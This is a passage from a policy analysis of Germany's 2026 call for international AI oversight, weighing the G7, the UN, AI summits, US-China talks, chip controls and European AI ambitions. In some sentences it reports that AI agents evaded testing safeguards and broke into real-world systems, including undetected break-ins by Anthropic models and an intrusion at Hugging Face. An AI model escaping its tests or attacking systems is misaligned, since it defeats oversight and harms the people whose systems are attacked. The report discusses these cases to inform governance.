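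Access was also closer to Germany's interests at the time. *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Rose, 2026) reported that Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in Evian that Europe needed to catch up on technology. Germany's reported message in June was therefore closer to the sovereignty part of the ministry's September statement than to the oversight part.

At the Evian summit, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session with G7 leaders for the first time, which shows that the G7 can at least convene the makers of the most capable models. The G7 Research Group took their participation as a sign that the summit's digital commitments had more substance than their modest number suggested. Six smaller developers also attended, including Germany's Black Forest Labs, which makes image models. No Chinese developer was on the published list.

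### Has Germany raised oversight there since September?

There is no public sign that Germany made a proposal on AI oversight in the G7 between the ministry's statement and early December. This is weak evidence that it did nothing, because the officials who prepare the leaders' meetings do much of the G7's work, and their drafts seldom become public. But it does suggest that Germany has not made the idea a prominent initiative.

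On 21 September, one week after the ministry's second statement, Germany took its clearest step elsewhere when Merz signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The appeal, published by the office of Finland's president, refers to AI systems that got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission, a threat very close to the one the ministry had described. The signatories want companies to test models before release and admit independent evaluators. They also call on UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

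Germany's earlier support for an international authority had come from Wildberger and his ministry. The head of government has now backed at least exploring one. The commitment is cautious, since a country can explore an institution for years without agreeing to create it. But it lists tasks the institution could have, which the ministry had not done in September, and names a forum that includes China.

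The published list of signatories contains leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission. Neither the United States nor China is on it. Carney and Merz are the only G7 leaders who signed, so Germany lacked the support of most of the G7 even for a request to explore the idea. The appeal remained open to other leaders.

On 9 November Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced a different text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. Nine heads of state or government signed it, including those of Britain, Canada, France and Japan, along with nine companies. Seven of the companies had been on the guest list for Evian, and the declaration lists the Evian meeting among the efforts it builds on. The German chancellor did not sign, but the German company Black Forest Labs did.

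The reason Germany did not sign the November declaration is unknown. Merz may have had a scheduling conflict or disliked some of the wording, and a missing signature does not show that Germany opposes the declaration. The absence is still surprising because Germany had argued for much of what the declaration contains. The declaration includes promises of common methods for evaluating frontier models, faster sharing of information about serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Developers also promise to build ways of shutting their models down, including during training and internal use, where it is unclear whether the AI Act applies. Canada was the only G7 member to sign both the September appeal and the November declaration.

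*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris text was too weak. The text supports that complaint, since it has no penalties and its signatories agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incident reporting would help. But companies and governments do make specific promises in it that outsiders can hold them to. Most of the G7 could agree on it, but the United States did not sign.

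### The other forums

The G7 is one of several places where governments discuss AI, and most of the others include China, the United States or both.

| Forum | United States and China | What it can decide | Germany's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Both belong to the UN; the US voted against appointing the panel's members, and China voted in favour | The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue brings governments together; neither can make rules | Co-led talks on the 2024 UN pact that called for both |
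| AI summits (Bletchley, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi) | Both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi; China did not sign at Seoul, and the US did not sign in Paris | Political declarations and voluntary company promises | Signed at all four |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | The US signed in 2024; China has not signed | Legal duties for states that ratify it, with an exemption for national security | Takes part through the EU, which signed |
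| Network of AI safety institutes | The US is a founding member; China is outside | Shared test methods and joint tests | Outside in March 2025; AISI Deutschland now works with several members |
| China's proposed world AI cooperation organisation | China leads it; the US has not joined | Nothing yet, as China was still setting it up in June 2026 | Covered by China's invitation to all countries |
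| G20 | Both are members | Political declarations by consensus | Member; backed the G20's AI principles in 2019 |

The German plan is difficult because no forum in the table includes both the US and China and can also inspect an AI developer. The forums both countries belong to produce declarations and reports. The convention creates legal duties but does not include China.

#### The United Nations

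The UN is the natural place for the institution that Merz and the other signatories want to explore. The Pact for the Future, a broad agreement that Germany and Namibia guided through negotiations in 2024, called for a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise what researchers know, while the dialogue lets all member states discuss policy. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

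These bodies could help governments agree on what the dangers are, which would make a later agreement easier, but they cannot inspect data centres. In February 2026 the United States voted against the panel's membership, which shows that it was unwilling to support even a body that only writes reports.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one drafted by the United States and one by China, and each country supported the other's. The texts were general enough for both to accept. An oversight body would need much more specific terms, including who gets inspected and what happens after a violation.

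The Security Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September, two days after the Finnish publication. Unlike every forum in the table, it can make decisions that bind all UN members. But the United States and China are permanent members with vetoes, so it could oversee them only with their consent. The Council would be much more useful for giving legal force to an existing deal between the two than for getting them to make one.

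#### The AI summits

The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, have the best record of involving China. Britain invited China while the Bletchley declaration was still open to negotiation, against the advice of some British politicians. China signed it, along with the United States, Germany, 25 other countries and the EU. The declaration recognised the potential for serious harm from frontier AI but committed its signatories to little.

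That agreement proved hard to repeat. China took part in the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. China signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, but the United States did not, after its vice president had warned against too much regulation. By then the summits' focus had also shifted from safety towards investment and the uses of AI.

Chancellor Olaf Scholz represented Germany in Paris. *AI meets public administration* (2025), an account on the website of the Federal Ministry of the Interior and Community, highlighted the need for European solutions and an alliance of more than 60 businesses that planned to invest €150 billion in European AI. Germany's interest in building its own AI was already prominent at a meeting that had begun as a summit on safety. The US and China both signed again at New Delhi in February 2026, but the text was broad and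 did not demand oversight.

For Germany, a summit's one advantage over the G7 is that the host can invite the US and China as equal participants. But a summit has no permanent body to continue the work between meetings, and each new host can choose another theme.

#### The convention and the network of institutes

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention requires governments to make sure that uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It would do little about the danger the ministry described, because it mainly covers AI's effects on people's rights, exempts national security, and sets up no inspectors for frontier developers. China is also unlikely to join a treaty built on European ideas of democracy and human rights.

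The network of safety institutes is much better suited to the danger, since its members test models. The United States and nine other members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris declaration recognised its role in making test results comparable between countries. Germany could contribute through AISI Deutschland, and technical experts may find it easier than ministers to talk to Chinese colleagues. But the members would first have to decide whether to admit a Chinese institute, and they would be reluctant to show Beijing some of their most useful findings, which are about weaknesses in American models.

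#### China's organisation and the G20

China has been building its own forum. In July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. On 17 June 2026, as the G7 leaders were finishing their talks in Evian, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that Beijing was speeding up the organisation's creation and invited all countries to join. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasted this offer, together with cheap or free Chinese models, with the G7's discussion of access for "trusted partners". Developing countries that don't expect to count as trusted partners have an obvious reason to find the Chinese offer attractive.

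Joining would put Germany in an organisation with China but probably without the United States, the reverse of its problem in the G7. Germany would also help establish an organisation whose rules China did the most to write. It could reasonably talk to the organisation without joining.

The G20 has the members Germany's plan needs, including all of the G7, China, India, Brazil and other large economies. Like the G7, it works by consensus and cannot bind anyone, and its 2019 AI principles are general and voluntary. The United States holds the presidency in 2026, which left little prospect of an oversight initiative this year. Britain follows in 2027, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that the British government wanted to bring international AI standards to the G20 that year. This is probably Germany's best opportunity in the near future,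 because the host would want the subject on the agenda and China would take part as a member, though Trump could still refuse to accept the result.

### A common Western position

At best, the G7 could agree on what its members want from China and what they would offer in return. If Germany, Britain and the US each made different demands, China could deal with whichever asked for least. A common position could begin with warnings about serious incidents, shared ways to test whether a model can break out of a closed environment, and a contact in each government who can be reached at any hour. China might find these easier to accept than inspections because they require it to reveal much less.

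The members would first have to settle a disagreement among themselves, however. European governments, Canada and Japan could take a position without the United States, but they do not control the models or most of the chips that China cares about. They could offer access to their markets and a say in technical standards, and the Netherlands and Japan make equipment that China's chip industry needs. Beijing would still want American developers to accept the same limits as Chinese ones.

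One could also argue that Western governments should not settle a position first at all. Governments that have spent months on a compromise are reluctant to reopen it, so China would receive a text it could only accept or refuse. Chinese leaders already object to small groups of countries setting the rules for AI, and accepting such a text would mean publicly dropping that objection. The argument has some support, since China signed the Bletchley declaration, which it had helped to negotiate, but stayed out of the Hiroshima process, which the G7 had designed without it. The comparison is imperfect because the Bletchley declaration also asked for less.

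The history of nuclear oversight, which Wildberger took as his model, suggests a way round this, which is for Western states to start the work alone but leave important questions open until their rival joins. Eight countries, among them the United States, Britain, France and Canada, drafted the first statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency without the Soviet Union. In 1956 the Soviet Union and three other countries joined the talks, and the twelve reworked the draft, including the rules on who would sit on the agency's board, before a much larger conference adopted it.

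If Germany wants to use the G7 this way, it should seek agreement there on a few aims and leave the design of any authority to talks that include China. Germany would also need the United States to want such talks, as it did in the 1950s after proposing the agency.

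## How have Washington and Beijing responded to calls for restraint and oversight?

Neither government appears to have answered Germany in public. Anadolu Ajansı's report on the ministry's statement included no reaction from Washington or Beijing, and the American and Chinese comments from those days were about Amodei and the chief executives who agreed with him. Either government may have replied privately. The best evidence of how they would receive Germany's idea is therefore what they said about the slowdown and what they agreed with each other in the following weeks.

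### Trump and the race with China

On 13 September, reporters at Donald Trump's golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but named none. He blamed the warnings on unspecified "negative forces", which he said were raising things that would not happen.

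The next morning, Trump wrote more bluntly on Truth Social, his social network, that the only control or "guardrails" AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*). He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and asserted that the administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

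Trump was talking about domestic regulation. He did not object to government power over AI companies, which his administration had used in June to block foreign access to some of Anthropic's models, but he rejected further control beyond his own judgement. An independent international authority would restrict that judgement much more than an American law would, so his objection applies even more strongly to Germany's proposal. In Shenzhen in November, he explicitly rejected global AI regulation. His belief that the winner takes everything would also lead him to demand stricter verification of any agreement.

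### Congress, Amodei's November plan and David Sacks

Other American politicians also spoke almost entirely about rules at home. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, expected officials responsible for cyber and science policy to meet that week. Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" and proposed one big meeting with industry leaders. But he opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and preferred that companies lead on safety, as Duster (2026) reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*.

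Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, wanted Congress to act immediately so that development could slow. His position was much closer to Amodei's, but neither Jeffries nor Johnson proposed a specific measure. Superville and Tang noted that even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry had failed in Congress over the years. They also described AI as a major election-year issue, largely because of data centres and electricity bills. Voters who object to a data centre near their town may support restrictions on AI companies without having a view on international oversight.

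David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, responded to the demand by telling the companies' leaders that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". This is a fair test of how much they would give up voluntarily. It is less useful as policy, because competition law may prohibit such an agreement among rivals, and if one company stopped alone, the others could continue.

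In November Amodei set out what he wanted from lawmakers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The main elements were:

- compulsory risk assessments by frontier developers
- testing by outsiders, and evaluators working inside the companies
- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

He still opposed a general pause. In June he had asked for the government to have the power to block a model's release, and the November outline extended government control to training. The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement most directly, since it would give people two or three months to examine a model before it began to influence its successor. Its value would depend on how they used that time. OpenAI had about six weeks between its first warning signs and the break-in at Hugging Face, and failed to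 prevent it.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The charge is strongest against compulsory assessments and testing, which a large company can afford more easily than a new competitor. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would mainly affect developers with the strongest models and could give others time to catch up. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by applying the rules only to the largest developers and having a public body choose the evaluators.

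The November outline and Sacks's criticism of it both concerned American legislation. Such a law would still matter to Germany because it would put trained evaluators inside the companies whose agents had attacked real targets in the summer, and an international body could later use the evaluators' methods and findings. But foreign governments would have no say in what the evaluators examined and no right to see their findings.

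### Beijing's objections

On Monday 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The report came out just before noon Berlin time, so Guo may have spoken before Germany's digital ministry said that oversight needed both the United States and China.

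The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan reported. The best-known phrase from the Chinese reaction, "Cold War playbook", came from an editorial in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, rather than from either ministry. Anadolu attributed a similar phrase, "Cold War tactic", to China as a whole in a headline that day. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the editorial conceded the essay might look like a rational statement about safety but said its real purpose was to curb Chinese AI. An editorial in a state newspaper indicates what the authorities are willing to see in print but does not commit the government to a policy.

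The Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on AI for robots and other physical machines at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as decisive for national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". On that view, Beijing has reason to treat Amodei's proposals as more than a private opinion.

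Xiang's complaint is well founded, since Amodei asked for both things in the same essay. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, described the problem without taking Beijing's side. If the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Lee thought each country wanted to keep the other from gaining a chokepoint over its technology.

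Beijing's stated alternative is fairly general. Guo called on all parties to promote "the open and inclusive development of AI", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Xi Jinping has called for a governance framework among developing countries and presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI. China is also setting up its own world AI cooperation organisation. This programme would spread the benefits of AI and increase China's influence over the rules, but it does not provide for foreign inspectors in Chinese laboratories.

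Chinese officials still acknowledge the dangers. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, recently called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. During his visit to Washington later in September, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump continued to dismiss fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Xi's language is closer to Germany's than Trump's is. But such statements are easy to make, and a government can keep AI under human control by its own definition without letting anyone else check.

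Most of Beijing's objections do not apply to what the German ministry said. In the published accounts, the ministry did not ask for restrictions on Chinese chips or promise to preserve an American lead. That gives Germany a somewhat better starting point than Amodei, although its choice of the G7 may have reduced that advantage.

### What the two governments agreed in September

The United States and China were already preparing to talk about AI when Trump rejected new controls. On Sunday 20 September, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, and the two sides kept controls on chip exports out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

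Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had already held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments can therefore agree on limits for AI in principle, at least when neither has to admit inspectors.

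At the end of Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the US and China announced that they would establish an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the next round was due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

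The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The phrase seems to be a new name for AI in general, so its use is not evidence that either leader had accepted Amodei's warnings. Xinhua kept "artificial intelligence" in its announcement.

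Most observers thought the summit had achieved little. *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (Holland and Brunnstrom, 2026) described personal diplomacy without big public breakthroughs. Analysts cited by CBS News still considered the new working groups important because they could keep disputes from escalating.

The incident channel could help if, for example, an American company lost control of a group of agents during a test and they broke into a Chinese electricity company. Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack by the US government. A quick warning from Washington, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, would make retaliation less likely and help the electricity company stop the agents.

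But a government can only pass on what it knows. In July, Washington could have given Beijing perhaps a day's notice of the Hugging Face intrusion before OpenAI went public. It could not have warned anyone about the break-ins by Anthropic's models, because the company had missed them for months. A reliable channel would therefore need companies to monitor their tests and promptly report incidents to their governments, which the two governments' announcements did not require.

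Much of the arrangement was still unclear by mid-November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models, but public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The next round of talks was still due on 17 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) had quoted Bessent six days earlier as saying the two countries had launched a new dialogue, but he may have meant the September agreement. It is uncertain whether the November round took place.

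### Distillation and the November chip rule

While the two governments set up these talks, they were also disputing how Chinese companies had built their models. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can give it some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost than developing them from scratch. The agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web.

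China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. It said that many AI companies use distillation and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", as Castillo and Chan reported. Distillation is a common technique and is not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. The dispute is partly about whether Chinese companies broke those terms on a large scale, and partly about how much of their progress came from doing so.

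The accusation makes oversight harder by giving companies in both countries more reason to resist inspections. American companies already had cause to worry about what information Chinese inspectors might take home, and those that believe Chinese rivals have copied their models will be even more reluctant. Chinese companies worry that American inspectors looking for safety problems would also look for evidence of distillation. An agreement could address both fears by using inspectors from third countries and limiting what they may report, but the inspectors would still need access that neither side has offered.

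Washington then tightened its restrictions on computing power. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, Chinese developers could rent American chips in data centres abroad. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The sources may want to show that the rule is harmful, and a complete loss of access is the worst case.

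If this account is roughly right, the American government is slowing down a leading Chinese developer while refusing to slow down its own developers. Amodei had asked for action against remote access in a September blog post, and Stan remarked at the time that China's commerce ministry was treating a chief executive's post as White House policy. Two months later, action against remote access was policy. The post may have had nothing to do with that, since American officials had their own reasons to restrict Chinese access to chips. But officials in Beijing who already suspected that safety was a pretext for containment now have better evidence for that view.

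In early December Congress was considering even stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill. Supporters can argue that the controls give the United States time to make AI safer before China catches up. That argument depends on American companies using the time for safety, and Trump has rejected new rules that would require them to do so.

### Room for the oversight Germany described

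The incident channel is close to the least demanding version of what Germany wanted. It involves both countries and deals with the kind of danger the ministry had singled out. The two governments agreed to it less than two weeks after the German statement, without any reported help from the G7. But it lacks the independence Wildberger had called for, because each government decides what to tell the other and neither has agreed to let anyone verify what it shares.

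Keeping chip controls out of the talks probably made this agreement easier, because the two sides could discuss accidents without first settling their largest dispute over technology. But it also makes a more ambitious agreement less likely, because it rules out trading access to chips for inspections. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed competition over technology among the questions the summit left unresolved.

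The AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations. Trade officials meet regularly and have authority to make deals, so AI should stay on the agenda as long as there are tariffs to discuss. But these officials are not experts in testing models, and a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks too. A separate group of technical specialists would be less exposed to trade disputes and could start by agreeing on which incidents are serious enough to report.

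The United States is currently the more obvious obstacle to international oversight, because President Trump has openly rejected the idea. China has endorsed global governance in general terms, but that does not show it is ready to accept oversight. No one has publicly offered Beijing a specific inspection regime that would also apply to American companies, and as long as Trump refuses oversight, Xi does not have to decide whether to accept one.

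Trump and Xi had planned two further meetings in 2026 after the Washington summit, one in China and one in the United States. The second is presumably the G20 summit in December, which Germany will also attend. The September agreement does not require Washington or Beijing to tell Berlin if an American or Chinese model attacks a German hospital, so Germany could use the summit to ask both governments to pass warnings on to other countries.

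## Can Germany want international oversight and faster AI development at once?

Germany has no seat in the talks that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September, and no right to a warning. The German government wants more European AI mainly because of this kind of dependence. Wildberger had been arguing for more European AI long before his ministry combined that goal with a call for international oversight in September, and a decision in Washington in June had made the goal much more urgent.

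### The June suspension and the VivaTech call

In the second week of June 2026, the US government put Anthropic's newest models under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Under American law, showing a controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even if it happens in the United States. Davies reported in *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* that the controls covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic then suspended the models for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly establish who was American.

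The order covered only the newest models, so German companies did not lose all access to American AI. But they learned that a model they relied on could disappear within days because of a decision they had no part in. MOZ's 16 June article *Schon abgehängt?* ("Left behind already?") described German worries about the AI race after the suspension. Members of parliament called the controls another wake-up call for Europe in a Bundestag motion, *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* ("Make Europe a base for AI").

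VivaTech, an annual technology fair in Paris, opened on 17 June, as the G7 leaders were finishing their talks in Evian. There the French and German ministers for the economy and digital affairs jointly called on Europe to build technological sovereignty quickly or risk becoming a spectator. France's economy minister, Roland Lescure, said some worry about AI was good but warned against letting fear decide. Wildberger spoke directly about the suspension, saying "rules can change overnight" and that sovereignty meant Europe could still act when they did. He denied that this was protectionism and called it "openness from a position of strength".

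The ministers directed their demands mostly at Europeans. Wildberger asked for courage and better execution, said governments could not manage the effort alone, and praised start-ups as the heroes. Both ministers said new Franco-German projects were the practical place to start. Davies reported no request that Washington restore access and no proposal for international oversight.

The "trusted partners" scheme that the G7 leaders discussed that week could help German users much sooner than a European frontier model, which would take years and a lot of money to build. But Washington could end such a scheme as quickly as it had imposed the June controls, which was Wildberger's point. A government could sensibly want the scheme for the next few years and European models later.

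### What Wildberger told parliament

Wildberger had already argued for European AI on 20 March, before the suspension, when he introduced the law that applies the AI Act in Germany. In *Rede zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*, Wildberger (2026) told the Bundestag that if Germany regulated away every risk from the start, others would set the standards and Germans could not build their own values into the technology. He described a young founder from Munich whose AI made production processes up to 20 percent more efficient. He said her first customer was an American company because the legal framework there was faster and deployment was simpler. "That must not happen to us," he said. The example is weak evidence of failure, because the start-up was exporting German AI to the United States.

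However, he described safety as a lasting advantage over competitors: "Sicherheit ist unser Burggraben" (safety is our moat). He expected trustworthy AI to do well in health care, public administration and industry. If he is right, strict supervision and growth support each other, because hospitals and public authorities have good reason to pay for systems they can vouch for. But this argument does not apply to a research model that gets out of a laboratory, because no customer ever sees that model.

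The German law mainly settles who supervises AI. The AI Act had required member states to name their authorities by August 2025, so Germany was late. Authorities that already supervise particular products continue to do so when those products contain AI, and the BNetzA coordinates them. The BNetzA also receives complaints from the public, advises companies and runs a scheme in which they can test new AI applications. It therefore has to promote innovation as well as help enforce the rules, and may find it hard to be strict with companies it is supposed to help. Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) welcomed the law on 11 June, the day the Bundestag was due to pass it, because companies would finally know who was responsible for what. The law was on the agenda of the Bundesrat, the chamber of Germany's states, on 10 July, according to the Hamburger Senat (2026).

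In March Wildberger also stressed that the government was deliberately not creating a new "KI-Superbehörde" (AI super-authority) with a huge overhead. Six months later he called for a global authority. He can defend both positions because the German law deals with ordinary products that existing authorities know well, whereas no authority inspects frontier developers worldwide. But a global authority would also need inspectors and a budget, and in the published accounts he has not said how large it should be or who should pay for it.

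#### What Germany wanted to loosen

Wildberger told parliament in March that the government was pressing for changes to the AI Act and was actively involved in negotiations on the "KI-Omnibus", a package the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the Act. Its best-known proposal was to delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that sorts job applications or assesses borrowers. At a digital summit in Berlin that November, Germany and France had called for a one-year delay to those rules.

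Those rules have little to do with models escaping from tests. A separate part of the Act sets out the duties of frontier developers, and the Commission's proposal left most of them unchanged. Germany could therefore ask for relief for high-risk applications and still want strict supervision of frontier models. The difficulty is more political, because a government has limited influence in Brussels and Germany appears to have used much of its influence over the AI Act to make compliance easier.

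On 8 September, Wildberger (2026) said in *Rede zum Haushaltsgesetz 2027* that Germany had successfully championed European rules that allow innovation and limit concrete risks, but he did not name the rules. He defined digital sovereignty as the ability to decide and act for oneself in every situation, even under pressure, and said it required one's own capabilities, strong alternatives and reliable partners.

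He gave the budget speech only days after proposing a global authority, but he did not mention international oversight. Budget speeches cover what a ministry pays for, so the omission is weak evidence of his priorities, though it suggests the ministry was not planning to spend much on the idea.

### How far behind Europe is

Wildberger told the Bundestag that Germany has just under 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity and 500 megawatts for AI. By 2030 the government wants to at least double the total and quadruple the AI capacity, to 2 gigawatts. A single campus in Abilene, Texas, which Crusoe developed for OpenAI, has a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, more than twice what all of Germany now has for AI.

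The figures also include data centres in Germany that belong to American cloud companies. These create jobs and are subject to German law, but they don't make Germany much more independent if their owners have to follow orders from the US government.

Quadrupling capacity in four years means growing by about 41 percent a year. Germany would catch up only if the leaders grew more slowly than that. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power has recently more than doubled each year. If that continues, Germany could meet its target and still have a smaller share in 2030 than it has today.

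Public funding is also modest. The draft budget for 2027 contains about €1.44 billion for the digital ministry, and a special fund adds about €3.75 billion. Of the total, around €2.6 billion is for broadband and around €1 billion is for digitising public administration, which leaves roughly €1.6 billion for everything else, including AI. Amazon told investors in February that it expected to make about $200 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. The comparison gives only a rough idea of the scale, because the German government expects companies to pay for most data centres and the research ministry has its own AI budget.

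Europe has few developers of large models, and Mistral, in Paris, is the best known. The Canadian company Cohere has bought Aleph Alpha, which was for years Germany's main hope in language models. Menhard described the purchase as the main result so far of the Sovereign Technology Alliance, a partnership between Germany and Canada.

On 15 September, the day after the ministry's second statement, Jarzombek told the broadcaster WDR that the United States and China were obviously the players in the debate about AI's dangers. He said Europe had no models of comparable power and was therefore "something between moderator and playing field", according to *Europa droht bei KI zum Zuschauer zu werden* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung.

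Jarzombek objected to the AI Act's complicated rules, but he also blamed large industrial companies for investing too little in European data centres. He called the EU's plan for publicly supported AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, complicated and slow, as he thought state projects always are. He said industry should instead place orders, so that Deutsche Telekom and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, would build what Europe needs. Schwarz had recently announced a data centre near Rostock that would cost billions.

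His two complaints aren't equally strong. Nothing in the AI Act stops a German carmaker from buying computing time from Telekom. If European data centres are held back by a lack of orders, looser rules would do little to help. He was also too dismissive about being a moderator. An international authority needs governments that both Washington and Beijing will talk to, and they may be more willing to talk to a country that isn't competing for first place.

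Wildberger said in November that Europe had to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Wildberger* (2026), and at the end of the month he still thought it could, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wildberger hält europäische KI-Aufholjagd für möglich* (2026). In his budget speech he said that Germany's opportunity was industrial AI, in which companies combine AI with their machines, data and knowledge of production. Leading in this field is a plausible aim because German manufacturers have data that American AI developers lack, but reaching the frontier in general-purpose models by 2030 is unrealistic on present figures.

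### Why the two aims can fit together

A government can want a limit that applies to everyone and still want its own developers to catch up while staying below it. Suppose the United States, China and Europe agreed that nobody may train a model above a certain level of capability without outside inspection. European developers are well below the frontier, so they could go as fast as they liked for years without reaching that level. In this sense, Germany can support oversight of the most capable models while seeking faster development of less capable ones.

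A halt in Europe alone would also do very little for safety, because the agents that attacked real targets during the summer ran on American models and European developers have nothing comparable. Europe would still give up income and expertise.

The ministry itself links the two aims through expertise. AISI Deutschland needs specialists, who tend to live where companies build AI. A critic could reply that evaluators do not need a frontier developer in their own country. Britain's institute tests the world's most capable models, which are developed by American companies. To do this, it needed money, good staff and access to the models. The ministry's argument therefore supports training researchers and buying computing power for them, but it does not show that Germany needs a frontier developer.

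The argument about bargaining power is better. Washington and Beijing will listen more to a country that has something they want, and nuclear supervision, which Wildberger took as his model, offers a German precedent. In the late 1960s West Germany had no nuclear weapons but did have a strong civil nuclear industry. It feared that inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would steal its industrial secrets. Together with its partners in Euratom, the European nuclear community, it secured an arrangement in which Euratom kept inspecting their plants and the International Atomic Energy Agency verified the results. Its civil industry gave West Germany influence without nuclear weapons, so the precedent favours building a serious AI industry more than joining the race for the most powerful model.

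There is also a legal reason to want more AI development in Europe. The Commission can already make demands of any company that sells in the EU, but a laboratory in Paris or Munich is also within reach of European courts and police. Without asking Washington or Beijing, Europeans can supervise frontier developers that work in Europe. This helps only if Europe keeps strict rules for them, and governments are often reluctant to be strict with a company they have spent years trying to create.

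### An argument that every country can use

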